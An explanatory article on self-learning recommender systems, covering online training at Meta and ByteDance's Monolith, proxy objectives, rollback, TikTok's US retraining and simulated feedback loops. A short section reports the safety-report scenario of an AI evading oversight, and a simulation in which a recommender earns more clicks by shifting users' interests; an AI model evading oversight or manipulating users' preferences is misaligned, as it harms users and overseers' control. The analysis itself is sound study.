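# Self-learning recommendation systems and the concern that they become harder to control

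## How a recommender learns from its errors, and what controlling it means

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items, such as videos, posts, news articles, songs, products or advertisements, to show a user and in what order. Large platforms depend on recommenders because they have millions or billions of items, and a screen has room for perhaps ten. Most recommenders learn from their users by recording engagement, meaning clicks, watch time, likes, replies, shares and similar actions, and using it to predict what people will do next. When a prediction is wrong, further training corrects it without an engineer having to find the mistake or rewrite a rule.

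That self-correction also raises a concern about control. As a recommender adapts and grows, its developers may become unable to say what it optimises for, notice when that changes, or undo the change. Judging this concern requires knowing which parts of the system correct themselves and which stay as people set them.

### From millions of items to a short list

Platforms keep their algorithms private, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) pieced together the general design from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The first step is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules. Retrieval, also known as candidate generation, then narrows the rest to around 500 items that might interest the user. A ranking model, the learned part of the system, predicts how the user would respond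 to each item. A formula combines these predictions into one score per item, and the scores set the order. Finally, a re-ranking step adjusts the list as a whole, for instance to stop five posts on one news story from appearing in a row.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives the same outline and adds that the re-ranking goals may themselves serve engagement, since a monotonous feed can hold people's attention today but drive them away over months. Google's teaching material for developers describes how YouTube narrows billions of videos to hundreds or thousands of candidates, from which a second model chooses the ten or so that a user sees.

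Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore Recommendations System* (2023) describes the stages in more detail for Instagram's Explore page. Retrieval there draws on several sources, including trending posts and posts similar to ones the user has liked or saved. Another source is a pair of neural networks, one for users and one for items. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and training moves a user's list close to those of the items the user engaged with. The system can then find candidates by looking up the items whose lists are nearest to the user's. A light model sorts the thousands of candidates, and a much heavier one scores the best 100. Engineers train the light model to imitate the heavy one's output, so it will tend to reproduce the heavy model's mistakes too.

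The form of the prediction step has stayed the same while the models around it have changed. *EASformer*, an October 2026 paper on industrial ranking, still defines the task as estimating the probability of a user action on each retrieved candidate, given the user's history and the candidate's features.

### One correction, step by step

The simplest model that produces such a probability is logistic regression. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, set out the version behind Google's search advertising at the time. The model holds a weight *w* for every feature *x* of the situation (who the user is, what the item is, and so on). It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

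p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Then the user acts. The outcome *y* is 1 if the predicted action happened and 0 if it did not. The penalty for a bad prediction is the log loss, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), which grows steeply when the model gave a low probability to something that happened. The slope of this loss with respect to the weights is simply (p − y)x, so the rule for reducing it is short:

new w = old w − η(p − y)x

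Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each correction. Google's deployed system used a refinement of this rule that keeps most weights at exactly zero to save memory. With the zeroing switched off, the refined version reduces to the rule above.

Suppose the model gives a 0.30 chance that a user will finish a video, which corresponds to a sum w·x of about −0.847. If the user finishes it, the error is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a feature value of 1, the weight on that feature rises by 0.1 × 0.70 × 1 = 0.07. The sum rises to −0.777, and the next prediction in the same situation is about 0.315.

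One finished video barely changes the forecast, but ten in a row would lift it to about 0.45. Had the user abandoned the video, the error would have been 0.30 in the other direction, and the weight would have fallen by 0.03. The method works because the steps are unequal. If users in this situation finish three videos out of ten, three rises of 0.07 cancel seven falls of 0.03, and the prediction stays around the true rate of 0.30 without anyone having to supply it.

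Production systems repeat this far too many times for a person to follow by hand. McMahan and colleagues described billions of predictions a day and billions of weights. Deep networks have since replaced the single layer of weights, so the error at the output now passes back through many layers. Meta (2026) reports serving advertising models with on the order of a trillion parameters.

The step also assumes that the outcome is known, but a click on an advertisement can come long after the advertisement appeared. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, 2019) reports that when the training system at Twitter treated every new example as a non-click until a click arrived, the model underestimated click rates. In the example above, the weight would fall by 0.03 when it should rise by 0.07. In live tests, methods that allowed for late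 clicks raised revenue per thousand requests by 55 per cent over the naive approach. So even the part of a recommender that corrects itself can learn a consistent error if the data arrive in a misleading form.

### What accuracy cannot settle

A user can like a post, reply to it, share it or hide it, and the model predicts each action separately. To rank posts, the system combines these predictions into a single score using numbers called score weights. Meta gives the Explore formula as a sum: a weight times the probability of a click, plus a weight times the probability of a like, minus a weight times the probability that the user asks to see less, and so on.

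Take two posts and only two actions, likes and replies:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, reply weight 1 | Score, reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

With the like and reply weights both at 1, post A ranks higher. If the like weight stays at 1 and the reply weight rises above about 1.7, post B ranks higher, and at a reply weight of 10 it leads by a wide margin. The four predictions are the same in each case and equally accurate. If post B is an insult that draws angry replies, the learning step will not demote it, because that step compares a predicted reply with an actual reply, and the prediction was right. Facebook made weight changes of this kind to its News Feed from 2018 onwards.

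Thorburn and colleagues make the same distinction in their account of the platforms, where engineers train the prediction models for accuracy and the company sets the weights separately. The weighted score is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developers want. Meta calls its Explore formula an approximation of the value that a post brings to a user.

A proxy can also become less reliable without anyone changing it. Thorburn and colleagues give the example of a platform that enlarges its like button. More people press it, so a like is weaker evidence that they valued the post. The model will learn the higher rate of likes in its next rounds of training and predict accurately again, but the weight on likes will still reflect their old meaning.

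In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) analyse mathematically how a platform should weight different user actions. They rate each type of action on how faithfully it reflects what the user values, how hard it is for content producers to manipulate, and how noisy its prediction is. In their model, users do best when more weight goes to actions that are faithful and less noisy, while producers do best when it goes to actions that are faithful and hard to manipulate. They then designed weights for Facebook from data on about 70 million shared web links. The weights that served users best also reduced misinformation and raised the quality of the sources, although neither had been a target. This result is encouraging, but it was calculated from recorded data and depends on having a usable measure of what users value.

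In practice the choice is partly automatic. Explore has hundreds of adjustable parameters, including the score weights, and Meta tunes some of them with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next settings to try. Engineers choose which parameters to tune, a goal metric and limits on how far other metrics may worsen, and the search looks for the best settings within those limits. *Online Ranking Combination* (Frigó and Kocsis, 2019) takes automation further with an algorithm that combines several ranking methods and relearns their weights as users make choices. The algorithm, tested on recorded data from five recommendation services, receives a higher reward the nearer the chosen item was to the top of the list. In both cases people still choose the goal metric or the reward, and tuning doesn't test whether they chose well.

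### Batch training, online training and stale data

The correction described above can happen on two schedules. In batch training, a platform trains a model on stored past data and then leaves it fixed until the next run. OpenMLSys' *Model Update*, from an open textbook on machine-learning systems, describes the cycle. The training system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters at one moment, and a test compares its predictions with stored data. If the checkpoint passes, it goes out to the servers that users reach; otherwise, training continues. In online training, the model keeps learning from new examples as they arrive, while it serves users. There are many stages between the two. Explore's ranking models, which Meta updates every hour, are near the online end, and ByteDance's Monolith, a system that can update a live model within minutes, is closer to it.

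Recommenders are updated quickly because of concept drift, the change over time in what users do in a given situation. A model fitted to last month's behaviour slowly becomes less accurate about this month's. New users and items appear that the model has learned nothing about. Interests shift, most visibly in news, where yesterday's leading story may be of no interest today. Advertising campaigns start and stop, and holidays change behaviour for a few days.

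In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) measured how much prediction quality falls at the Russian search company Yandex when parts of its ad-ranking system are out of date. The system stores a summary of each user's long-term history and combines it with recent activity when it needs to choose an advertisement. The design that Yandex deployed scored 11.7 points higher than the existing ranker on desktop search, on the paper's scale of prediction quality. Five-day-old user summaries lowered the score by 0.38 points, while a six-month-old model lowered it by 3.40. They conclude that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the summaries.

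The two lags differ greatly in length, though, and the summaries lost more per day than the model did. The figures support the conclusion that a model left alone for half a year gets noticeably worse, but they provide little evidence on whether a platform gains much by updating every minute instead of every day. The gain probably varies with the content. Fast updates are easier to justify for a live football match than for a catalogue of films.

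Meta has nonetheless worked hard to shorten the delay between training a model and using it. *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025), written by Meta engineers for the @Scale conference series on large computing systems, reports that an updated model took three to six hours to reach the servers in 2021. By 2023 the engineers had cut this to between 10 and 30 minutes, chiefly by sending only the parts of the model that had changed most. Since 2024 they have streamed individual pieces as soon as training alters them, and the delay is about one minute. The live model is a mixture of old and new parts during such an update, but the engineers found that this does not harm the predictions of many recommendation models.

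Faster updates leave less time for checking. Meta's engineers let the owners of each model choose among three ways to release an update. The slowest is to test it for tens of minutes, then run it on a tenth of the servers for another 15 minutes before sending it to the rest. The middle option is to spend a few minutes on light tests. The fastest is to make only basic checks, send the update at once, and rely on quick detection and rollback if something breaks. The engineers acknowledge that this last option is a bet that failures are rare and do less damage than fresh updates do good.

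### Four abilities

Control over a recommender can mean many things, from a user's settings to a regulator's powers. For developers, it means being able to state what the system optimises, predict what a change will do, detect when the system behaves in ways they didn't intend, and reverse that behaviour. A team may have some of these abilities but lack others. For example, it may be able to roll back any update within minutes but be unable to tell when an update needs rolling back.

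Instagram had around ten models running on graphics processors at the start of 2023, according to a talk description from @Scale. By May 2025, Meta's *Journey to 1000 Models* (2025) counted more than 1,000 models of all kinds, though the two counts may not cover quite the same things. Instagram has so many models because Feed, Stories, comments and notifications each need ranking, each ranking has several stages, and teams run experimental variants of every stage on live traffic.

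By the engineers' own account, product teams kept separate records of which models were in use, if they kept any. The teams had no common definition of prediction quality, and problems went unnoticed. An on-call engineer who received an alert had to find the model's owner to learn what the model did and how important it was. If the faulty model was a small experiment, the engineer could end it and send its traffic back to the main model, but a faulty main model could not be switched off because the product ran on it.

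Meta's remedy was a central register of models and their purposes, plus a measure called model stability. This measure checks two properties of each of a model's predictions. Calibration is the ratio of predicted to actual rates of an action, and should be close to 1. Normalised entropy compares the model's log loss with that of a predictor that always guesses the average rate. Lower is better, and a value of 1 means the model does no better than that guess. A model counts as stable only if all its predictions stay within healthy ranges on both. Meta reports that after the change, teams found previously hidden faults in their models and fixed them faster.

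That is good evidence that control can recover after a period of rapid growth, but it covers only one kind of failure. Model stability measures whether predictions match what users did. In the example of posts A and B, the model could pass that test whether the reply weight was 1 or 10, so a platform could have 1,000 stable models and still be promoting quarrels. Detecting that requires a measure other than prediction error, such as a survey asking users about their feeds.

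The effect of a change is also hard to predict. Meta can estimate offline how new parameter settings would perform, but only where its offline measures closely track the live ones. The live search by Bayesian optimisation sometimes takes more than a month. During that time, the people being measured also adapt. Producers who learn that replies now count for more will write posts that provoke replies. Milli and colleagues include this strategic behaviour in their model.

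Reversal, the last of the four, has become technically easier as updates have become faster. But restoring last week's parameters does not undo what users watched, followed or got used to in the meantime, and the next model will still train on the records of it.

### Losing control without resistance

In writing on AI safety, "loss of control" usually suggests something more dramatic. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, uses the phrase for a hypothetical case in which an AI system operates beyond anyone's control. It describes this as more likely if the system's goals conflict with those of its developers or of society. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* links such scenarios to systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. Experts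 disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are.

Little of that applies to the recommenders described so far. The learning step uses a prediction, an outcome and a learning rate, and has no term for the developers or their attempts to change the system. Developers lose control of such a system through ignorance, when they do not know what it is promoting or why, or through dependence, when they know but rely on it too much to stop it. The unnoticed quality problems at Instagram were an example of ignorance, and the main model that nobody could simply switch off was a modest, temporary example of dependence. The concern about self-learning recommenders is mainly about ignorance and dependence, and does not assume that the software resists anything.

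In its strongest form, the concern is roughly that automatic correction works only towards a target somebody chose, so a better model pursues a mistaken target more effectively. The data cannot expose the mistake, because they record how people responded to what the recommender showed them. Its recommendations shape their behaviour, which then becomes the next training data. The number of models, parameters and automatic tuning processes grows until no single person can describe what the whole system favours, and updates go out faster than anyone can review them. Revenue comes to depend on the result. The developers can still change any part of the system, but they no longer know which change to make or what they would lose by making it. All of this can happen without a dramatic failure on any particular day, which is partly why the concern is hard to confirm or refute.

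The main reply to the concern about control is that adaptation makes a system easier to steer. Hand-written rules, or a model retrained twice a year, respond slowly and awkwardly to a change of purpose, while an adaptive recommender can begin to fit a new objective within the hour. The engineering literature offers some support for this. *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (2018) finds gradual, continuous adaptation more reliable and safer than automatic retraining from scratch, which can go wrong when the training period includes a holiday or corrupted data.

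In *Using Control Theory for Stable and Efficient Recommender Systems*, presented in 2012, Jambor, Wang and Lathia controlled a recommender in the engineering sense, using a standard feedback controller of the kind that holds a machine at a set speed. The controller compares the recommender's accuracy with a reference value. It then uses the present error, the sum of past errors and the rate at which the error is changing to calculate how many new training examples to feed in. In experiments on a standard set of film ratings, it kept accuracy close to the chosen level.

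The reply is right about speed, but online training contributes less to it than the reply implies. Changing the reply weight from 1 to 10 reorders posts A and B at the next request, without retraining. Online training then quickly updates the predictions once users and producers start to behave differently under the new weights. These quick updates advance a badly chosen objective as effectively as a good one.

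Controlling a recommender requires measuring its current state. The controller could hold accuracy steady because accuracy was measurable at every step and two estimated parameters were enough to describe how it responded to new data. Jambor and colleagues suggest that the approach could extend to any aspect of a live system, provided someone can define how that aspect depends on the input. Platforms are close to meeting this condition for clicks and watch time. Measurements of whether people are glad of what they watched, or whether a feed makes its users angrier, are slower and sparser, and a system that adapts within a minute can change a lot between them.

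## ByteDance's Monolith: updating a live model within minutes

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, built Monolith to keep training recommenders while they serve users. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) explain the design, measure how much predictions improve when updates reach users sooner, and acknowledge that they gave up some reliability for speed. ByteDance updates parts of the live model every minute or so but saves a recovery copy only once a day.

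Liu and colleagues name BytePlus Recommend, a service ByteDance sells to other companies, as the product that uses Monolith. They give short-video ranking as an example of a business that needs fast updates, but they never mention TikTok, so their paper does not show that TikTok's feed runs on Monolith.

### From a tap to a training example

When a user taps on an advertisement, the tap goes into one queue. The features the system used for its prediction, such as who the user was and what the advertisement was, go into another. A program called the joiner pairs each tap with its features. Records can arrive in any order, so the joiner matches them by a unique key given to each request.

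Some actions, such as purchases, come days after the request, and the features of every request from those days would not fit in memory. The joiner therefore moves features that have waited too long to disk. When an action arrives, the joiner checks memory first and then the disk.

People ignore most of what a recommender shows them, so ByteDance leaves many of these non-responses out of the training data to keep them from vastly outnumbering the responses. This makes responses look more common than they are. If two people in a hundred click and the system keeps one non-click in ten, the training data contain two clicks for about ten non-clicks, and a model trained on them would predict a click rate of about 17 per cent. Monolith corrects for this when the model serves users. In this example, it would divide the predicted odds by ten, which brings the prediction back to 2 per cent.

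The joined example goes into a third queue. A training worker picks it up, fetches the relevant parameters from the training servers, compares the prediction with what the user did and sends back a correction. Another program copies the same examples into storage for batch training, which ByteDance uses to train a new version on past data when engineers change the model's structure.

So far the tap has changed only the parameters on the training servers. Users get their recommendations from separate serving servers, so nobody's feed changes until Monolith copies the new parameters to those servers.

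### A vector for every user and item

Most of a Monolith model is embedding tables. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that the system learns for one user, one item or one value of some other feature. If a user keeps finishing cooking videos, training shifts that user's vector so that the model predicts the user is more likely to finish the next one. The rest is a neural network whose weights all users share. It takes the vectors for a user and an item and predicts what the user will do.

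Many platforms save memory by hashing, which uses a formula to assign each user's or item's ID to one of a limited number of rows. Two users can share a row, so that one person's behaviour alters the other's recommendations. Liu and colleagues tested the effect on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, by hashing 162,541 users into 149,970 rows. A model with a separate row for every user and film made better predictions than the hashed model throughout training. Separate rows also gave better results in a live ByteDance model.

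Monolith keeps the rows separate with cuckoo hashing, which gives each ID one possible place in each of two tables. If a new ID's place is taken, the system puts the new ID there and moves the occupant to its own place in the other table. That may displace another ID, and the moves continue until every ID has a place. If the moves loop, the system rebuilds the tables.

Tables that accepted every ID would soon fill the memory, so an ID gets a vector only after it has appeared a minimum number of times. A probabilistic filter excludes some more IDs. Vectors expire after a set period of inactivity. Engineers choose the minimum for each model and the expiry period for each table.

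Liu and colleagues argue that this loses very little, because a vector trained on a few examples is poor anyway, and the model rarely needs the vector of an outdated video or an inactive user. That is plausible for average accuracy. But new users and obscure items account for few of the predictions in that average, so it is a poor measure of how well the system serves them.

### Old and new parameters side by side

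ByteDance's production models take up several terabytes. Sending a whole model to the servers that answer users would strain the network. It would also need twice the memory, because the servers must keep answering users with the old copy while the new one arrives. Monolith therefore sends only part of the model at a time.

In any short period, training changes the vectors of only a small share of users and items. Monolith keeps a list of the vectors that have changed since the last update and sends only those, about once a minute. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 100,000 vectors change in a minute. If each holds 1,024 four-byte numbers, the update is about 400 megabytes.

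Monolith copies the shared network weights to the serving model once a day, when traffic is lowest. Every training example contributes to these weights, but they change slowly because each one reflects an enormous amount of data.

The live model therefore combines parameters of different ages. At three in the afternoon, an active user's vector may be a minute old, while the network weights date from the night before and the vector of a rarely watched video from last week. The training servers update the network all day, so they have adjusted the user's vector to work with this afternoon's network, but the serving servers combine it with last night's. Liu and colleagues saw no conspicuous loss of quality from this mismatch.

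### How much the speed gains

Liu and colleagues measure prediction quality by AUC ("area under the curve"). For an advertising model, AUC is the chance that the model predicts a higher click probability for a randomly chosen impression that led to a click than for a randomly chosen one that did not. They multiply it by 100, so guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100.

ByteDance's researchers first simulated online training on a week of public data from the advertising company Criteo. They trained the model on the first five days in the ordinary way, then divided the last two days into 10, 50 or 100 consecutive pieces, roughly equivalent to updating every five hours, every hour or every 30 minutes. For each piece, they copied the latest parameters into the serving model, scored its predictions, and then trained the model on that piece. The comparison model received no updates after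 the fifth day.

| Time between updates | AUC, online training | AUC, batch training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

Online training performed better in every comparison, but the gains from shortening the interval shrank quickly. Cutting it from five hours to one added 0.12 points, and cutting it from one hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but they simulated nothing shorter than 30 minutes, and the gains were already small by then.

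ByteDance also compared online with batch training for one of its advertising models in a seven-day A/B test (a randomised comparison on live users). The paper reports a daily "AUC Improvement %" of between 14.0 and 18.1, averaging about 16.

The live gain was more than 30 times as large as the best gain on the Criteo data, which was just under half a per cent of the batch score. If the live figure is also a percentage of the batch score, it would lift a batch model with an AUC of 75 to about 87. The percentage may refer to something else, such as the part of the score above 50, but on that basis the best Criteo gain would still be only about 1.3 per cent. Perhaps the batch model in the live test was much older, or had no vectors for many new advertisements. Liu and colleagues do not give the model's age, define the percentage or explain the gap. Both tests favour online training, but the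 live figure is not a reliable measure of how much it helps.

AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions. If engineers forgot the correction for the missing non-clicks, every predicted click rate in the earlier example would be several times too high, but the order and the AUC would stay the same. A formula that adds predicted clicks to predicted likes and shares would then give clicks far too much influence.

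The paper's results all concern prediction or the resources needed to run the system. Liu and colleagues do not report whether people were more satisfied with what they saw or whether their feeds became narrower.

### One recovery copy a day

A training server that breaks down loses all updates made since its last snapshot, a saved copy of its parameters. Liu and colleagues expected that updating every minute would require frequent snapshots, which take substantial computing resources for a model of several terabytes. To their surprise, daily snapshots caused almost no loss of quality.

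They explain this with arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 servers share the parameters, and each has a 0.01 per cent chance of failing on a given day. One will then fail about every ten days. If the system has 15 million daily users spread evenly over the servers, the failed server holds the vectors of 15,000 users, or 0.1 per cent. Those users lose up to a day of updates. Averaged over the ten days, this affects 0.01 per cent of users a day. The network weights lose very little, since only one server's share reverts by up to a day and the weights change slowly.

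This argument holds for machines that fail by chance, one at a time, but bad data can affect all of them together. If a software bug recorded every pause in scrolling as a like, all 1,000 servers would train on the false likes, and the cleanest copy available might be last night's. Restoring it would erase up to a day of updates for all 15 million users.

How much that would matter depends on which of the two test results is more typical. On the Criteo data, a model that missed two days of training lost less than half a point of AUC, so engineers could go back a day with little loss in performance. If the live gains of 14 to 18 per cent are typical, going back would reduce performance much more, and a company might put it off while it looked for another fix. Liu and colleagues do not report a test of restoring a whole model.

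Daily snapshots also make it harder to investigate a particular recommendation. An engineer investigating why a user saw something at three in the afternoon would need the model as it was then, and no snapshot contains it. In principle, the engineer could replay the stored examples from the last snapshot onward, but an exact copy would require their original order and the time of every transfer to the serving servers. The paper describes no procedure for this.

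The Monolith paper doesn't describe any test between training and serving like the one a saved model must pass in batch training. ByteDance can test a new design that way and monitor the live model's accuracy, but each minute's vectors go straight into use, so a bad update would first show up in the predictions users were already getting.

### Live updating since Monolith

Other companies, such as Meta with its one-minute delay, now work at similar speeds. *PIT* (2026) describes a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that sends new parameters to its serving system in real time. This recommender is generative: it produces a code for the item to recommend instead of scoring a list of candidates. Training also revises the codes, and the system updates its index of them alongside the parameters. To restore an earlier version, engineers would need both the old parameters and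 the matching codes.

Other designs update more slowly but may make past versions easier to examine. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint of its model every 10 minutes and sends it to the servers that handle user requests. Each version that reaches users is therefore saved first, although keeping them all would mean storing 144 a day. The system can also train several candidate models on the same stream of user events as the deployed one, so engineers can evaluate a replacement before they switch.

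A user's feed can still change even if the model keeps its old parameters. SONA maintains a running profile of each user's last 72 hours, up to 1,000 events, and new events in that profile can change what the model recommends.

Late responses still limit how fast such systems can learn. *CS3* (2026) describes a retrieval model in live use that waits after displaying each item before training on it. A longer wait catches more of the late clicks that Twitter's system had counted as non-clicks, but the model then learns from older behaviour. The paper describes online learning as widely adopted in industry and acknowledges that it complicates training.

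Some researchers want to avoid sending updates from training servers to serving servers. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) presents LiveUpdate, a research design that trains the model on the serving machines. The researchers tested it on up to 16 machines and project from a simulation that training would still take less than 10 minutes on 48. If platforms adopted this approach, they would lose a natural point at which to inspect an update before it reaches users.

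### Retraining TikTok's US algorithm

A company that distrusts what a model has learned can also retrain it on different data. TikTok's new American owners promised to do this in January 2026. The case is unusually public, although much more is known about the promise than about the retraining itself.

A 2024 US law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American operations. Its supporters feared, among other things, that the Chinese government could use the recommendation algorithm to influence what Americans see. The resulting joint venture, TikTok USDS, has a majority of American investors, and ByteDance holds a 19.9 per cent stake. According to the terms published by Silver Lake, one of the investors, the venture would retrain, test and update the algorithm on US user data and keep it in Oracle's American cloud. Fortune (2026) reported that the retraining would use only US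 data.

The venture did not start with its own algorithm. Fortune (2025) had already reported a proposal to license it a copy of ByteDance's. The Atlantic Council's *TikTok’s new ownership structure doesn’t solve security concerns for Americans* cites a December memo from TikTok's chief executive indicating that ByteDance would keep the intellectual property and charge the venture a fee.

In a letter of 6 March, the venture's general counsel told the White House that it was "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) quotes the letter in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act*. Partly on that basis, the office concluded that a ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applied. The summary of its opinion goes further than the letter and treats the revision as already done. The office relied on the venture's own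 account and cites no independent check of the retraining.

In May, Senator Edward Markey (2026) wrote to the venture's president that the venture had published neither a timetable nor a progress report. He asked whether the retraining covered the whole recommendation system or only parts of it, and whether "user data" included people's behaviour or just their profiles. In January, KTVU's *TikTok deal creates U.S.-based version, but questions remain about algorithm* had noted that the company had not specified what changes users might see.

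These details matter because "retraining" can mean very different things. Engineers could start again from random parameters, which would remove whatever the old values contained. Or they could continue training the existing parameters, and the US data would determine how much the old values changed. In an embedding table like Monolith's, a vector that no new example used would stay the same until it expired.

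Neither method changes the code, the set of actions the model predicts, or the weights that combine those predictions into a score. If someone had built a preference for certain content into those parts, retraining the prediction model would not remove it. If the venture trained on its existing records, even a model that started from random parameters would learn from what Americans did with videos the old system had picked for them.

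Within days of the deal, users reported feeds full of irrelevant foreign videos, searches that failed and videos that wrongly appeared to have no viewers. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a court filing by two investors in TikTok's competitors and a former ByteDance employee, collects these complaints and blames the new owners' inexperience. TikTok's American company attributed the faults to an outage at an Oracle data centre.

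It is speculation that the strange feeds appeared because retraining had wiped out what the system knew about people. The missing views and failed searches fit an outage better, since training a ranking model does not erase view counts. The irrelevant videos could have come from either cause. A model that cannot fetch a user's vector or history has as little information about that user as one that has just started learning, so the user could not tell from the feed which had happened.

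The deal's other safeguard was a review of the source code. Markey cites a Justice Department official's declaration that TikTok's algorithms contain about two billion lines of code, and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. He also points out that a thorough review delays every update, including urgent security fixes. Reviewers could not tell from the code alone what the model had learned to favour, because that depends on the parameters.

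The new owners also need people who understand the system. In its 2024 challenge to the law, TikTok told the court that an entirely new team of engineers would need years to learn the code well enough to maintain it. The company had an obvious interest in making a separation sound impossible, but the petitioners in *Tan v. Trump* allege that the American venture still relies on ByteDance staff to maintain and develop the app. *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (menow.fr, 2026), which summarises an October investigation by Politico, reports that American employees regularly work with ByteDance's international teams on new features and moderation. It adds that the investigation presented no evidence that the Chinese authorities control TikTok's recommendations.

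## Simulated feedback loops: learning only from what was shown

Monolith can correct a prediction within minutes of a user's response, but a recommender learns only from responses to the items it shows. It picks those items using the same estimates that the responses are supposed to correct.

Suppose a recommender chooses between two topics. Users click on 50 per cent of the videos it shows them on topic A and 60 per cent of those on topic B, so B is the better choice. The recommender starts by showing each topic five times. By chance, A gets three clicks and B gets two, so the estimated click rates are 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. If the recommender always shows the topic with the higher estimate, it now shows A. Further data bring A's estimate down to about 50 per cent, which is correct. B's estimate stays at 40 per cent because the recommender has stopped showing B, so it keeps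 showing A.

If A gets too few clicks for a while, its estimate could fall below 0.4, and the recommender would show B again. There is about a one in three chance that this ever happens, most likely within the first few showings. Otherwise the recommender keeps showing A forever and loses one click for every ten videos.

Routine monitoring, such as the calibration check that Meta runs on Instagram's models, would not reveal the loss. The recommender predicts a click rate of 0.5 for the videos it shows, and users click on half of them.

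The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some items the model does not rank highest in order to learn about them. If 25 exploratory showings of B bring 15 clicks, B then has 17 clicks from 30 showings. Its estimated click rate rises to about 0.57, and the recommender switches to B.

Exploration can be random, but two standard methods concentrate it where the estimates are uncertain. The upper confidence bound method, or UCB, adds a bonus to each topic's estimate that shrinks the more often the topic is shown. Thompson sampling draws a random guess for each topic from the range of click rates that fit the data so far, then shows the topic with the highest guess. If A is well established at 0.5 and B has two clicks from five showings, Thompson sampling would show B about one time in three, and would soon collect the data needed to correct the error.

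### When the user's interests drift

In this example people's tastes stay the same and only the estimates go wrong. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study what happens when showing an item changes a user's interest in it. They represent the user's interest in each item by a number, positive for liking and negative for dislike. If μ₀ is the list of these numbers at the start and μₜ the list after t rounds, they define two kinds of degeneracy, each of which must occur with probability 1:

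- weak degeneracy: lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞, so the distance from the starting interests eventually exceeds any limit, though it may shrink again in between
- strong degeneracy: lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞, so the distance grows without limit and the interests never return

Weak degeneracy is easy to meet. Even an interest that rose or fell by one step with each coin toss would meet it, because a random walk eventually passes any limit. The proof of strong degeneracy also assumes that steps have a maximum size and that high interest tends to rise further and low interest to fall further.

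Jiang and colleagues also give a simple linear model for an item that the recommender keeps showing:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

With b = 0 and a starting interest of 1, a user in the simulation has a 73 per cent chance of clicking. If k is 0.01, the user is heading towards an obsession, and after 100 showings their interest reaches 2.7 and the chance rises to 94 per cent. If k is −0.01, the user is getting bored, and after 100 showings their interest falls to 0.37 and the chance to 59 per cent. We cannot work out from the mathematics which kind of user is more common.

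Jiang and colleagues simulated dynamics that they knew to be degenerate. One user sees five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking an item changes the user's interest in it by a small, item-specific amount, and ignoring it changes that interest by the same amount in the other direction. The researchers compared five recommenders. One picked items at random, one used UCB and one used Thompson sampling. They gave an "oracle" the user's exact interests, and an "optimal oracle" information about which items would increase the user's interest fastest.

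The user's interests drifted under all five recommenders, fastest by far under the optimal oracle, followed by the oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice. Under every recommender except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. Greater accuracy made the drift faster, which counts against the idea that a better model is safer. The optimal oracle also collects the most clicks in the long run, so in this model a recommender could get more clicks by changing its user's interests.

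Exploration slowed the drift only when larger amounts of random noise were added to the oracle's rankings. A little noise sped up the drift, because it randomly exposed items that reinforced themselves more strongly than the user's initial favourites.

Adding new items helped more. With a fixed pool, at least one item must keep reappearing indefinitely. When the pool grew in proportion to the square root of time, the drift stopped under random choice and nearly stopped under UCB. Thompson sampling needed a pool that grew at a steady rate, and the two oracles degenerated however fast it grew. Real platforms add items constantly, but an "item" in this model can also be a category, so a thousand new videos on the same subject may not count as new items.

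The simulation assumes that interests reinforce themselves and shows what follows. It provides no evidence that they do, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a platform cannot observe interests directly. They also treat users and items as independent of each other. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) argues that this assumption contradicts collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's choices from other people's.

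### Training on the last model's choices

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulate a community of users whose tastes stay fixed in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They use "algorithmic confounding" to mean that a click reflects both what a user likes and what the recommender showed them, but the training data do not separate the two.

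Their 100 simulated users each consume one item per round. A user multiplies the value they expect from each item by a factor that falls with its position in the list, then takes the item with the highest result. The factor for position n is n^(−0.8), or about 0.16 for tenth place, so a user chooses the tenth item over the first only if they expect it to be more than six times as good. The resulting data strongly reflect the order of the list.

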